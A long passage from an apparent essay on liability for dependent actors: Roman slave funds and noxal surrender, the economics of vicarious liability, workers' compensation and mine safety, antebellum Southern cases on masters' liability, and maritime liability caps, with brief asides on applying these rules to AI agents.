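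The victim of a theft could claim against the fund only to the extent that the theft had enriched the master. Otherwise, the size of the fund did not affect what a stranger could recover. If the cloth shop's slave was worth 300 and negligently burned down the house next door, a master who was not himself at fault could surrender the slave and lose only 300, even if the fund held 2,200. Labeo, an earlier jurist, allowed at least one exception. If an undertaker's slave robbed a corpse he was preparing for burial, the claimant could bring an action modelled on the one for managers, as well as the actions for theft and insult.

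Zwalve calls slaves with a peculium the Roman equivalent of modern companies, although he notes that masters were liable separately for their slaves' wrongs. The comparison works for trade debts, but a modern company's limited liability also caps accident claims, which the peculium did not. A "digital peculium" that capped accident claims over AI agents would therefore go beyond its Roman model.

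The two kinds of liability affected each other. A master who paid damages in a noxal action could deduct them from the fund, but one who surrendered the slave could deduct nothing. Suppose the master of the insolvent shop pays a neighbour 300 to keep the slave. He can now deduct 700 instead of 400, which leaves the lender and the weaver 300 to claim instead of 600, so they bear the cost of the slave's wrong. While the shop was solvent, the master would have borne it, because he owned whatever remained after the debts.

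### Who watched the slave

The fund let masters profit from trade without conducting it themselves. According to Zwalve, senators and other wealthy Romans thought it beneath them to run a business in person, and safe long-term loans paid only about 4–6% a year in the first century AD. A slave with a fund could earn them more while limiting their possible loss.

Masters with limited liability still had a reason to supervise, because their own money was at risk. Suppose the three levels of oversight cost the same as on the courier's delivery round (0, 20 and 45) and leave the same risks (10%, 4% and 1%) that the shop will collapse. A master whose liability is limited to the fund loses 600 in a collapse. His expected total costs, including oversight, are 60, 44 and 51, so he chooses basic oversight. A master who has appointed the slave as manager stands to lose 1,200, so his expected totals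 are 120, 68 and 57, and he chooses full oversight.

The *actio tributoria* gave masters a reason not to supervise, since a master who supervised was more likely to learn of the trading. If basic oversight ensures that he learns of it, he stands to lose 750 instead of 600, and his total rises from 44 to 50. That is still less than his total with full oversight or with none, so the rule does not change his decision in this example.

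The result is very different if the master finances the shop mainly through loans. Suppose his whole stake of 1,000 is a debt that the slave owes him. If he does not know of the trading, he can deduct all 1,000 after the collapse, and the outsiders get nothing. If he knows, he shares the assets with them and loses about 545. He therefore does best not to supervise or find out about the trading. The jurist Pomponius required debts between master and slave to have a genuine legal basis, which ruled out invented ones. But a real loan was enough, and the master's right to deduct it was probably the fund's greatest weakness as an incentive to supervise.

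Creditors did part of the supervising. If a slave obtained a loan by claiming he would spend it on his master's affairs and then used it for something else, the master owed nothing for enrichment, even if the slave usually kept such promises, because Ulpian expected the lender to find out how the money was used. Creditors who noticed trouble early also had an advantage, because the first to obtain a judgment had priority. But Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci observe that no creditor could control how much the slave borrowed from the others. Creditors also had to learn what the slave owed his master, who had reason to overstate it.

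The hope of gaining freedom and keeping the fund gave a slave his own reason to manage it well, which replaced some of his master's supervision. A slave could often buy his freedom with money from the fund, although that money legally belonged to his master. By the time of the jurist Marcian, in the early third century, a slave could complain to the city prefect or provincial governor if his master accepted the agreed price and then refused to free him. A slave freed during his master's lifetime could also keep the fund unless the master expressly reserved it. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014) reports that some masters promised freedom once the fund had grown by a set amount.

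Such a slave had a reason to look after the business even when nobody was watching. He also had a reason to avoid wrongs, since the master could deduct from the fund whatever the slave stole from him and any noxal damages the master paid. But a promise of freedom could also encourage gambling. Suppose a slave has a fund of 1,000 and will be freed when it reaches 2,000. A venture with one chance in three of doubling the fund and two chances in three of losing it would leave him with 667 on average, less than he started with. It may still be his quickest way to freedom, and his creditors would bear part of the loss.

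Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci note that, besides these incentives, masters could readily use force to discipline slaves. They suggest this is one reason the legal sources contain few traces of conflicts within the management of these businesses.

### Why the businesses stayed small

Most of the surviving evidence concerns small or medium-sized businesses. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci attribute this to the cost of supervision and the difficulty of borrowing. When several masters owned a slave together, a creditor could sue any one of them for the full amount available, and that master had to recover the others' shares. Each owner therefore had to watch the rest. If watching one person costs *m*, the total is 2*m* for two owners, 6*m* for three and 90*m* for ten. The total would grow more slowly if one owner inspected the business and reported to the others, but they would have to trust him.

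Some slaves had underslaves, which gave the master another level to supervise. Ulpian considered a case in which the slave knew that his underslave was trading but the master did not. The master kept his priority for what the underslave owed him, but the slave lost priority for his own claims. The slave's knowledge therefore did not weaken the master's claim, so the master had less reason to ask what his slave knew.

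Roman accounts made supervision harder because they mostly listed debts and credits for each activity, without double-entry bookkeeping or independent audits. Lenders could protect themselves by charging more interest or demanding security, but both limited how much a business could borrow. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that these businesses could be small and still be important. They base this on the problems that jurists discussed and on economic theory, and do not measure the size of Roman firms or the cost of supervising them.

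Hansmann and colleagues identify another weakness, which appeared when the master became insolvent. In a modern partnership, the firm's creditors have first claim on its assets. A Roman fund's creditors apparently had to share it with the master's personal creditors, even though they could not claim his other property. Suppose a fund holds 1,000, the slave owes outsiders 1,200 and nothing to his master, and the master has personal debts of 2,400 and no other assets. With first claim on the fund, the outsiders would receive 1,000. If they share it with the personal creditors in proportion to the debts, they receive about 333.

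Hansmann and colleagues call this arrangement an "anti-entity", because it could leave business creditors worse off than if the law had not separated the fund at all. They admit that the sources are unclear. Their main evidence is that creditors of a special fund for sons serving in the army had priority, which suggests that creditors of ordinary funds did not. Two specialists, Di Porto and Solazzi, think that creditors of ordinary funds had priority too. Hansmann and colleagues also see a possible benefit in denying business creditors priority. If these creditors had come first, a master close to insolvency could have moved his property into a fund and let the slave gamble with it at the expense of the master's personal creditors.

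Scholars disagree about how common slave-run firms were. In 1984 Di Porto described them as a way of organising individual and collective businesses with limited liability. Zwalve takes a similar view and lists banks, factories, shops and schools run by slaves with a peculium. Critics cited by Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci reply that no one can tell how widespread jointly owned firms were, and that modern ideas about companies do not fit the Roman economy. Bürge, one of these critics, argues that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that such firms were unstable because any owner could demand a division of the common property.

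The legal texts cannot settle this dispute, because jurists wrote about difficult cases whether or not they were common. The strongest doubts concern firms with several owners. These doubts matter less for the incentives of a single master whose slave kept a shop, since his right to deduct and his loss of priority did not depend on how common the arrangement was.

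## Liability without fault for animals, servants and employees

Some owners owed full damages for what a dependent actor did, even if they had chosen and supervised the actor carefully. They could neither surrender the wrongdoer nor limit their debt to a fund. Rome had a few rules of this kind, and employers are now usually liable in this way. The rules base liability on different facts: where the harm happened, an animal's species, what its owner knew, or the job the wrongdoer was doing.

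### What triggers the liability

Roman ship's captains, innkeepers and stable keepers had to pay for theft and damage by their staff. Miceli explains that they were liable even if they had not authorised the wrong or known about it. One reason he cites is that fault was hard to prove, since a guest whose cloak disappeared overnight could hardly show what the innkeeper had failed to do. According to Justinian's textbook, such employers were also partly to blame for using bad people. Ulpian wrote that a captain was liable in full for hired hands, because he should have looked into their honesty, but could surrender his own slaves instead of paying. Ulpian thought the captain deserved some indulgence for manning the ship with whatever slaves he had.

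Under English common law, if cattle or sheep strayed onto a neighbour's land, their owner paid for the crops they ate, even if his fence was sound. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a bear or tiger, was liable for the harm it did because of its species. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable as if it had let a wild elephant loose.

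For dogs, horses and other domestic animals, the *scienter* rule (from the Latin for "knowingly") made the keeper strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise the victim had to prove negligence. The rule resembles Proculus's view of the tenant who kept slaves he knew to be habitual criminals. The *scienter* rule gives the owner of a known biter a strong reason to lock it up, but an owner who has never looked into his dog's temper faces less risk of liability. Courts reduced this advantage by treating the knowledge of a servant in charge of the animal as the owner's own. Despite the popular saying that every dog gets one free bite, they also did not require an earlier bite.

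Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation, business or livelihood escapes liability if he proves that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. The code originally made both keepers strictly liable, and the legislature added the exception in 1908. A family therefore pays for harm done by its riding horse however careful the family was, while a dairy farmer can defend himself by showing that he checked his fences. This is hard to reconcile with the common argument that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it.

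For employers, the trigger is a tort that an employee commits within the scope of the job.

### The case for making the owner pay

The first premise of the argument for employers' liability is that employers control their employees by selecting, training and directing them. *Beyond master-servant (2005)* argues that organisations ultimately determine whether the people working for them try to take worthwhile precautions.

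The employer also takes the profit and can usually pay when the employee cannot. It must pay for accidents that happen even when it is careful, so, as under any strict liability rule, it has a reason to take precautions that no court could check and to give up work that is not worth its full cost.

In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Sykes asked when these advantages are real. He compared a rule under which only the agent (his term for anyone who works for someone else) is liable with one that lets the victim sue the agent, the employer or both. If the agent can pay any judgment and the two can cheaply reallocate the cost by contract, the choice of rule should have little effect. For example, a driver who was solely liable could get the company to cover him, and a company that was liable could require the driver to reimburse it.

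The choice matters when the agent cannot pay. Suppose the driver has savings of 300, causes harm of 1,000, and is the only person liable. The driver and the company together avoid 700 of the loss. With a 4% risk of an accident, this saves them an average of 28 per round, so they have little reason to buy insurance that would protect the cyclist. Capping liability in this way usually leads to too little care and too much activity. Sykes notes that a risk-averse agent may also carry a risk that the employer could bear more easily.

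Control and profit do not always make someone liable for another person's acts. A taxi passenger chooses the driver, benefits from the trip, and can withhold the tip or ask him to slow down, yet courts do not make passengers pay for accidents. Sykes thinks this is less obviously right than most lawyers assume. He thinks the best argument against making passengers liable is the cost of the lawsuits, since passengers would have to defend themselves and then try to recover the money from drivers they would never meet again.

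### Owners who cannot see the work

Vicarious liability works well when an employer can easily observe how careful its agent is. The employer tells the agent what to do, and dismisses the agent or refuses to pay if the agent disobeys. The problem is harder when the employer learns of carelessness only after an accident.

Suppose the courier company hires the driver for a single trip and cannot watch him, so it can reward or punish him only according to the result. A serious accident already costs him his entire savings of 300, so threatening a larger penalty achieves nothing. A bonus for safe arrival might work. However, vicarious liability also makes his services less valuable to the company, so his pay may fall. He would then have less to lose and could become slightly less careful. Sykes thinks this effect is possible but probably minor, and that the reduction in excessive activity usually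 outweighs it.

An employer can also use sanctions that courts lack. A court cannot award more than the victim lost, so if a minor accident costs 100 and a serious one 1,000, it can take 100 from the driver for a minor accident and 300 for a serious one. The company's contract could in principle impose a penalty of 300 for either. If the risk of a minor accident is 5% and the risk of a serious one is 1%, this penalty raises the driver's expected payment from 8 to 18.

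The advantage is greater in long-term employment. Bankruptcy protects a driver's future earnings from the victim, but his employer can still fire him. If the job is worth 500 more to him than the next best one, he stands to lose 800 in a serious accident instead of 300. The employer has to decide on raises, promotions and dismissals anyway, so considering accidents takes little extra work. Occasional inspections also help, because the agent does not know when the next one will come.

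Some carelessness does not respond to financial incentives. Sykes suggests that many road accidents come from lapses of attention, and that drivers already fear for their own safety. Vicarious liability would then do little to change how they drive, but it would still stop the company from running rounds that are not worth their full cost. Vehicle maintenance, however, takes time and money, so a driver who owns his van may neglect the brakes if his employer never inspects them and pays for the accidents.

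### Agents who could pay for themselves

Vicarious liability can also weaken a deterrent that already works. Suppose the driver has 1,000 and chooses the precautions himself, at the same costs as before. If he alone is liable, he takes full care, as the company did when it owed the whole loss. Now suppose the victim can sue the company, which cannot see what precautions the driver takes. The company has a legal right to make him reimburse it, but Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely do so, partly because the right costs too much to enforce. If the driver expects to pay nothing, he saves 45 by taking no precautions, and the combined cost of a round rises from 55 to 100.

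This objection is strongest for a solvent agent who does a one-off job out of the employer's sight, and much weaker for an ordinary employee, who has little money and wants to keep his job. The law roughly follows this distinction, since it generally doesn't hold people liable for the acts of *independent contractors* (workers or firms that control how they do the job).

### Hiring a contractor instead

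The exemption also lets companies avoid liability. Suppose the courier replaces its employees with self-employed drivers who each have 300. Like the company with its liability capped at 300, each driver takes no precautions and expects to pay 30 per round. If competition among drivers keeps their prices close to cost, the company pays about 30 for the risk instead of 55, although the combined cost is higher.

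American courts traditionally decided who was an employee by asking whether the hirer controlled, or had the right to control, the physical details of the work. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, listed ten factors, including the skill required, who supplied the tools, how long the job lasted and whether the worker was paid by time or by the job. Sykes finds that many of these factors are relevant to how well the hirer can observe or discipline the worker. But the list omitted the worker's ability to pay damages. It also included the control that the contract gave the hirer, so a company could reduce its liability by agreeing not to supervise.

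Disputes over petrol stations show how hard it can be to tell an employee from an independent contractor. When an operator injured someone, the victim often sued the oil company that owned or supplied the station. Courts looked at who set the opening hours and prices, and some considered a clause requiring clean toilets. In about two-thirds of the roughly 60 cases in one collection that Sykes cites, the court held that the operator was an independent contractor.

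In *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* (1965), a service station operator poured petrol into a hot carburettor. The can caught fire and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who was severely burned. The operator had no apparent training as a mechanic, little if any insurance and no assets to pay damages, and he went bankrupt about eight months later. He was the station's eleventh operator in less than seven years. Cities Service owned the land, the building and the main equipment. It had cut his rent to one dollar a month for several months, and later guaranteed him earnings of $335 a month for three months. The courts still held that he was an independent contractor because he ran the station from day to day, so Cities Service paid nothing.

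Sykes argues that vicarious liability would almost certainly have been better here. The oil company could have inspected the station when it delivered fuel, required insurance, or closed a business that could not cover its accident costs. He would not hold every supplier liable. If a village grocer sells some petrol and a customer slips while buying bread, the oil company is no better placed to prevent the fall than the bakery that supplied the bread.

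Under court-made rules, someone who hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work, such as digging beside a public road, is liable if the contractor fails to fence the hole, but not if a workman building the fence drops a hammer on a pedestrian. Sykes defends this distinction because a hirer can check for a fence in one visit but cannot constantly watch how workmen handle their tools.

The law also makes some duties *non-delegable*, meaning that an owner remains liable even if he hires a contractor to do the task. This is easy to justify for roadworks, where the hirer can see whether there are barriers and signs. Some courts have also held car owners liable for a mechanic's bad brake repair. That is harder to justify, because few owners can judge such a repair and holding them liable may reduce the mechanic's incentive to do it well.

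The same dispute could arise over software. Gabison and Xian assume that people who use AI agents control them enough to be vicariously liable, but a deployer that cannot change the underlying model might compare itself to the car owner.

### Did no-fault liability make workplaces safer?

The studies that come closest to testing these arguments concern *workers' compensation*, under which an employer pays part of an injured employee's losses regardless of fault. Before that, the worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then he could lose if he had accepted a known risk, a fellow worker had caused the accident, or his own carelessness had contributed to it. Some states first passed employers' liability laws that weakened these defences. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states adopted workers' compensation.

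The switch to workers' compensation greatly increased what employers owed. Fishback and Kantor estimate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000) that the family of a worker killed on the job could previously expect only about half a year's earnings, after allowing for the chance of receiving nothing. Under the new laws, payments were worth about two to eight years' earnings in most states.

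The comparison with the cyclist is imperfect because she had no control over the driver, while an injured worker could often have prevented his own accident. Compensation gave employers more reason to prevent injuries but gave workers somewhat less, which economists call *moral hazard*. The effect on accidents therefore depended on whose precautions mattered more.

In 1976 the economist James Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states from 1900 to 1940. About 87% of these deaths happened in workplaces. He compared each state's death rate with the national rate and controlled for safety regulations. Death rates fell after states adopted either employers' liability laws or workers' compensation. Fishback and Kantor's summary of the study doesn't give the size of the reduction. They warn that Chelius divided deaths by the size of the labour force, which is a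 poor measure of the hours people spent near dangerous machines.

Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 with more control variables. He found the same fall when he used Chelius's method, but other methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance. He also found that a federal law limiting employers' defences on interstate railways reduced accidents there. The evidence from factories therefore points weakly towards better safety.

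The result in coal mines was the opposite. Fishback studied 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. Employers' liability laws were associated with a 20% higher death rate and workers' compensation with a 28% higher one. The 20% increase meant one more death for every 965 men working an average year. Buffum found increases of 25% and 19% in a separate sample. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but the coal data were more reliable than the factory data because federal agencies recorded the hours and days miners worked.

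Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to the cost of supervision. Miners earned money for each ton they dug or loaded, and many worked in separate "rooms" far from the entrance. A miner could earn more by finishing a load before he propped up the roof. Under negligence, he would probably have received little or nothing for an injury from a roof fall, because the employer could blame his carelessness. Assured compensation made the risk more attractive, since most roof falls did not kill anyone and a miner could reasonably expect to survive to collect the money.

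To stop this, the employer would have had to keep checking every room. Fishback and Kantor suggest that visiting sixty men could take a mine foreman all day, while a factory foreman could probably meet as many in two hours and watch the rest of the floor from a catwalk. Factory owners could also fit blades and gears with guards, which protected workers even when no supervisor was there. Mine owners introduced first-aid teams and safety training, partly to lower their insurance premiums, but they found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to hire enough supervisors.

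The courier example leads to the same choice. If a mine foreman needs an eight-hour day for what takes two hours in a factory, supervision costs four times as much. Basic oversight then costs 80 instead of 20, and full oversight costs 180 instead of 45. Including expected accident losses, the total is 100 with no oversight, 120 with basic oversight and 190 with full oversight. An owner who is liable for the entire loss of 1,000 would therefore choose no oversight. Raising the damages could change this, but only by making him spend more on supervision than it saves in accident losses.

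Fishback and Kantor argue that miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade safety for higher earnings. That assumes the miners judged the danger correctly, and it leaves out the families of those who died.

Evidence from coal mining suggests that mine owners could reduce accidents, at some loss of productivity, when they had enough reason to. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines how a mine disaster affected other mines in the same state by raising their expected cost of future accidents. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines were 18–80% lower, depending on the type of accident, and productivity was 11% lower. There was some evidence that the mines also employed more managers. The study does not compare liability rules.

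Later evidence on deaths is more favourable to no-fault liability. In a study with Michael Moore, Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation. The estimates imply that fatality rates would have been over 20% higher without workers' compensation. The likely reason is that more dangerous firms paid higher premiums, and the resulting incentive to improve safety outweighed any moral hazard.

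Less serious injuries show a different pattern. *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, which Chelius wrote before his study of machinery deaths, compared 2,627 factories in 13 states using 1967 injury data and found higher injury rates where employers had to cover a larger share of accident costs. Most later studies that Fishback and Kantor review also link more generous benefits to more non-fatal injuries. Minor injuries cost employers less and are easier to exaggerate, and higher benefits encourage workers to report them, so the increase may overstate the actual change in safety.

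Chelius offered three possible explanations for his result but tested none of them. Employers may worry less than workers about uncertain losses, or may be able to insure against them more cheaply, and either would give employers less reason to prevent accidents. Getting staff to work carefully may also cost employers too much, in which case some factories had the same problem as the mines.

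## How courts in the American slave states chose between the rules

Before the Civil War, judges in the American South had to decide who paid when a slave injured someone or destroyed property. They could let the master surrender the slave, cap the master's liability at the slave's value, treat the master like any other employer, or leave the loss with the victim. States made different choices for the same kinds of harm, and judges often justified theirs by how far they thought masters could control slaves. *As If the Injury Was Effected by the Natural Elements of Air* (Morris, 1982) compares the cases. The cases are good evidence of how judges reasoned about oversight, but they don't show whether masters supervised more closely where the law made them pay.

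### Louisiana's right of abandonment

Louisiana was the only slave state that did not use English common law. Article 180 of its Civil Code, which followed Roman law, made a master liable for all the damage from his slave's crimes and torts. Under article 181, he could escape this liability by abandoning the slave to the victim within three days of the judgment. The victim then had the slave sold at public auction, kept what he was owed and gave the master any surplus. If the price did not cover the damage, the victim bore the rest of the loss.

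A master who had ordered the act could not use article 181 to cap his liability and owed the full damages. Roman law had been stricter, since a master also lost the cap if he knew of the wrong and could have stopped it.

In 1847 the Supreme Court of Louisiana let an owner abandon a slave who was already in prison. Two years later, after the state had taken a convicted slave and compensated his owner, the court let the owner hand over that money instead of the slave. A slave with years of hard labour ahead of him presumably sold for less, so a serious crime could reduce what the victim collected.

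In *Gaillardet v. Demaries* (1841), a hired slave carelessly drove a heavy cart into a gig. The hirer argued that only the slave's owner was liable. The court held that the victim could sue either of them and made the hirer pay $200. It called the owner's liability "absolute" because it came from ownership, whether or not the slave was acting under the owner's authority. The hirer was liable only for the slave's carelessness on the job and would have owed nothing if the slave had hit the gig on purpose. The hirer's liability was therefore narrower than the owner's, even though he directed the slave's daily work. However, he could not cap it by giving up the slave, because he did not own him.

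Absence did not excuse an owner. In *Griffing v. Routh* (1856), the owner was in the North when his overseer sent two slaves to catch a runaway hiding under a pile of fodder. One of them thrust a broadsword into the pile to frighten the runaway out, and killed him. The runaway turned out to belong to someone else, and the court held that the absent owner had to pay for the dead man or abandon the slaves responsible.

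### A planter who refused to listen

*Boulard v. Calhoun* (1858) concerned an owner who had heard about the wrong in advance. Antoinette Boulard kept a small shop on the Red River, opposite Meredith Calhoun's four cotton plantations. Calhoun's general manager, Benjamin, and a neighbouring planter named Murray decided to drive her out because she traded illegally with slaves. One night in May 1856, two of Calhoun's overseers each brought ten slaves to her shop. They put Boulard and her goods on a flatboat and burned the building.

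Murray and Benjamin had told Calhoun about the plan. He called it outrageous and illegal, refused to have anything to do with it, and went to his room. Benjamin later told one of the overseers not to mention it to Calhoun.

A jury awarded Boulard $5,000, which the court cut to $1,000, the highest estimate of her actual loss. Justice Buchanan thought the overseers were really responsible, and that Calhoun would not normally be liable for them because he had not hired them to do this work. But Calhoun had been warned, and the opinion holds him liable because he should have "peremptorily forbidden" anyone to use his slaves for it. This ground is narrower than the one in Morris's account of the case, in which article 180 forced a reluctant judge to hold an innocent master liable.

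Calhoun could easily have forbidden the plan outright, and doing so might have saved him $1,000, so the decision gave owners who heard of a planned wrong a good reason to act. It also gave owners a reason to avoid learning of such plans, because the court's reasoning suggests that Calhoun would have owed nothing if Murray and Benjamin had never consulted him.

### Listed wrongs in Missouri and Arkansas

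Missouri and Arkansas passed statutes that made masters pay for certain wrongs committed by their slaves. Missouri's statute listed offences against people and property and capped the damages at the slave's value. In *Stratton v. Harriman* (1857), a slave burned down Licklider's barn, killing Stratton's $300 stallion. The Supreme Court of Missouri held that the offence was against the barn, so Licklider could sue the slave's master but Stratton could not.

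Stratton lost because the court read the list of offences strictly. The cap probably made no difference. According to Bourne's overview of American slavery, the nearly 4 million slaves in the country just before the Civil War had a market value of $3.1–3.6 billion, or roughly $800–900 each.

Arkansas set no cap, but its list also left gaps. In *McConnell v. Hardeman* (1854), a slave took a horse and rode it away. Morris explains that the statute covered killing, maiming or poisoning domestic animals but not taking one, so the master owed nothing. The judges suggested the legislature make masters liable for every trespass by their slaves, up to the slave's value. They thought this would encourage masters to be vigilant without exposing them to ruin.

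### South Carolina's two versions of one case

In 1802 South Carolina's judges considered a case about a fire that had spread from a field owned by a planter named Trice. His slaves had carried fire to the field where they were working, as was usual. The morning was still and the fire burned down, but around midday the wind revived the embers, and the flames destroyed a corn-house and 300 bushels of corn belonging to a neighbour, Snee. Trice was away from home. The jury awarded Snee the full value of the corn, although Judge Bay had advised them that Trice was not liable.

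The judges unanimously ordered a new trial. According to Bay's own report of *Snee v. Trice*, they held that a master was not liable for what his slaves did without his knowledge or approval. They made exceptions for acts he had ordered and for slaves who served the public, such as ferrymen, blacksmiths, tailors and millers. The second exception protected customers, who could often take their horses to a different blacksmith, but not a neighbour like Snee, who could not choose who lit fires next to his corn. Hansmann and Kraakman's argument about strangers and contract partners supports protecting strangers like Snee more than customers.

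Another judge, Brevard, reported *Snee v. Trice* very differently. In his version, the judges agreed that masters were liable for their slaves' carelessness in authorised work, just as they were for their servants'. They ordered a new trial only because the facts and the law needed a fuller hearing. Brevard's report was still unpublished in 1838, so for more than thirty years lawyers had mainly Bay's version to rely on.

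In *Wingis v. Smith* (1825), Justice Nott followed Bay and refused damages for a slave's gross negligence. In 1832, however, the state's appeal court made masters pay for damage by slaves who had navigated schooners carelessly. In *O'Connell v. Strong* (1838), the court declared that the law no longer distinguished slaves from other servants for negligence in authorised work. But the worker in that case was a hired white man, and the jury had found for his employer, so the court did not need to decide anything about slaves. In *Brown v. Griffin* (1860), the court still called *Snee* the leading case and left the general question open.

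### Could masters control their slaves?

Nott argued in *Wingis* that a master's own interest was a better safeguard against careless slaves than any liability the law could impose. He offered no evidence, but the claim is plausible where the same carelessness threatens the master's property. Suppose a fire would destroy 1,000 of a neighbour's property and 300 of the master's, and the costs and risks are those of the courier example. Without liability, the master counts only his own 300 and chooses no oversight. He would choose full oversight only if his own loss exceeded about 833.

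Bay told the jury in *Snee* that full liability would put masters at the mercy of their slaves, who could ruin them by committing whatever wrongs they liked. Chief Justice Ruffin of North Carolina repeated the argument in *Parham v. Blackwelder* (1848), where a slave had cut timber on someone else's land. Buchanan used it in *Boulard* to refuse punitive damages. The argument is least convincing in Louisiana, where a master who had not ordered the wrong could abandon the slave and lose nothing more. The Arkansas judges' proposal would have answered the same objection in other states, but it would have had the usual weakness of a low cap.

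Judges also objected that masters lacked the power to prevent harm. The judges in *Snee* described slaves, in racist terms, as stubborn people whom a master could not control, especially from a distance. Justice Napton of Missouri put the argument more carefully in *Ewing v. Thompson* (1850). Another slave had killed the plaintiff's slave, and the killer's owner allegedly knew that he was violent and let him go about freely. Napton answered that a master could not lock up a person like a dangerous animal and had no power of life and death over him. He concluded that, "the power of the master being limited, his responsibility is proportioned accordingly."

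If masters could not influence what slaves did, liability would have improved supervision very little, as in the coal mines. It could still have discouraged them from using slaves for dangerous work. But some masters clearly could have prevented the harm. In *Leggett v. Simmons* (1846), an owner had let slaves have liquor and watched two of them fight. According to the Mississippi Supreme Court, he went back into his house when the quarrel seemed to die down, and in the morning one of the slaves was dead. The judge, quoted by Morris, thought the owner deserved blame for lack of care, but the court did not hold him liable because he had no criminal part in the killing. Trice, too, could have made rules about fires near his neighbour's buildings before he left home.

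The usual reply was that control brings responsibility. Morris suggests that full liability in the civil law may have rested on this idea, so that a slave's wrong counted as the master's failure to control him. Ruffin himself had written in *State v. Mann* (1829) that a master's power over his slave "must be absolute". Morris points out that absolute liability would logically follow, but Ruffin rejected it in *Parham*. He argued that one person should not answer for another's wrong, and that victims of penniless free servants were no better off. This comparison leaves out the fact that the law prevented the slave from owning anything and gave all he earned to his master.

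In *Cawthorn v. Deas* (1835), the judge writing for Alabama's supreme court acknowledged that someone injured by a slave acting without authority was as badly off as if "air, or fire" had caused the harm. He nevertheless felt bound to apply the English rules on masters and servants.

### The influence of people who owned no slaves

Fewer than a quarter of white Southerners held slaves, according to Bourne. The others could be harmed by slaves' wrongs without profiting from slavery, and Morris argues that their resentment pushed some judges and legislators towards wider liability for owners.

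In the Tennessee case *Wright v. Weatherly* (1835), a slave named Andrew had stabbed another slave, Jerry, to death in a fight. The trial judge told the jury that Andrew's master was liable whether or not he knew of the act, and the jury awarded Jerry's value to his owner. Justice Green's court reversed the judgment but urged the legislature to adopt the Roman noxal rule. In a passage that Morris quotes, Green called such a law fair among slaveholders and "imperiously required" for the majority who owned no slaves. The legislature did not act. The Arkansas judges likewise hoped that wider liability would reduce "jealousy and ill-feeling" against slaveholders.

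Bourne's population figures allow a rough check. The last column gives the master's liability to a stranger for a slave's deliberate wrong that the master neither ordered nor knew about.

| State | Slaves as share of population, 1860 | Master's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 10% | Listed offences, up to the slave's value |
| Tennessee | 25% | None |
| Arkansas | 26% | Listed wrongs, without a cap |
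| North Carolina | 33% | None |
| Alabama | 45% | None |
| Louisiana | 47% | All wrongs, up to the slave's value |
| Mississippi | 55% | None |
| South Carolina | 57% | None |

Missouri and Arkansas fit Morris's explanation. Louisiana does not, but its liability rule came with its civil-law code. Morris suggests that Tennessee's legislature did nothing because the state was older and more attached to the common law, but calls this speculation. The explanation is plausible but far from proved, because there are so few states to compare and only two judges mentioned non-slaveholders.

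### Who bore the punishment

Judges who refused damages expected other means to deter wrongs. Bay's report of *Snee* mentions, but does not specify, "salutary checks" that worked better than suing masters. Morris thinks Bay may have meant either that a decent master would compensate an injured neighbour without being sued, or that the slave could be prosecuted. Ruffin argued in *Parham* that the slave could still face criminal punishment. In Arkansas, a master could settle with the victim of a lesser offence and punish the slave himself, without a trial.

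Wahl (2009), in *Treatment of One's Slaves, Servants, Animals, and Relatives*, explains that judges gave masters wide freedom to discipline slaves partly because private punishment cost everyone except the slaves less than public law did. Wahl also finds that judges stepped in when a master's treatment of his slaves might harm people with legal standing. The liability cases fit that pattern less well, since Stratton and Jerry's owner had standing and still recovered nothing.

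The enslaved person thus bore much of the burden of deterrence, even where he had little choice or had done nothing wrong. The judges in *Snee* doubted that Trice's slaves were to blame for the fire. Louisiana's code made masters pay in addition to the slave's punishment. An overseer had sent the men in *Griffing* to the fodder-house, and their owner could satisfy the judgment by giving them up for auction. Enslaved victims also had no claim of their own. In *Gaillardet*, the collision also injured the slave driving the gig, but the court refused damages for his injuries because he did not belong to the plaintiff.

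## What capped liability has done to safety in modern industries

The Southern judges who argued over whether liability would make masters more vigilant had no figures, but some exist for modern industries in which an accident can cost far more than victims can collect. Liability caps for shipowners, parent companies and nuclear operators put only a limited fund at risk, as the Roman peculium did, but these caps also apply to strangers harmed in accidents.

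### Shipowners

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851 to encourage investment in American shipping. The current version, *General limit of liability* in the U.S. Code, caps an owner's liability at the value of the ship plus its *pending freight*, the money it earned on the voyage. Courts value the ship after the accident, so an owner whose ship sinks may owe little beyond the freight. If that amount is too small, the owners of most seagoing ships must add enough to provide $420 per ton for deaths and injuries, but this requirement does not apply to tugs, barges or fishing vessels.

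The cap covers only losses that occur without the owner's "privity or knowledge". This knowledge rule is harder on owners than the Roman one, which required the victim to prove that the master knew of the wrong. Under the Act, once the victims have shown negligence or an unseaworthy ship, the owner has to prove that he did not know of it. If the owner is a company, courts also count what its managers should have known, so managers cannot preserve the cap by leaving inspection reports unread.

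Many other countries follow a 1976 convention that bases the fund on the ship's tonnage and makes the cap much harder to break. Victims must prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably result, so an owner can supervise badly and still keep the cap. In the English case *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the owners of a ship that had hit a tanker conceded that their captain had grossly failed in his watchkeeping, but argued that the other side had no realistic prospect of breaking the cap.

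### The Deepwater Horizon

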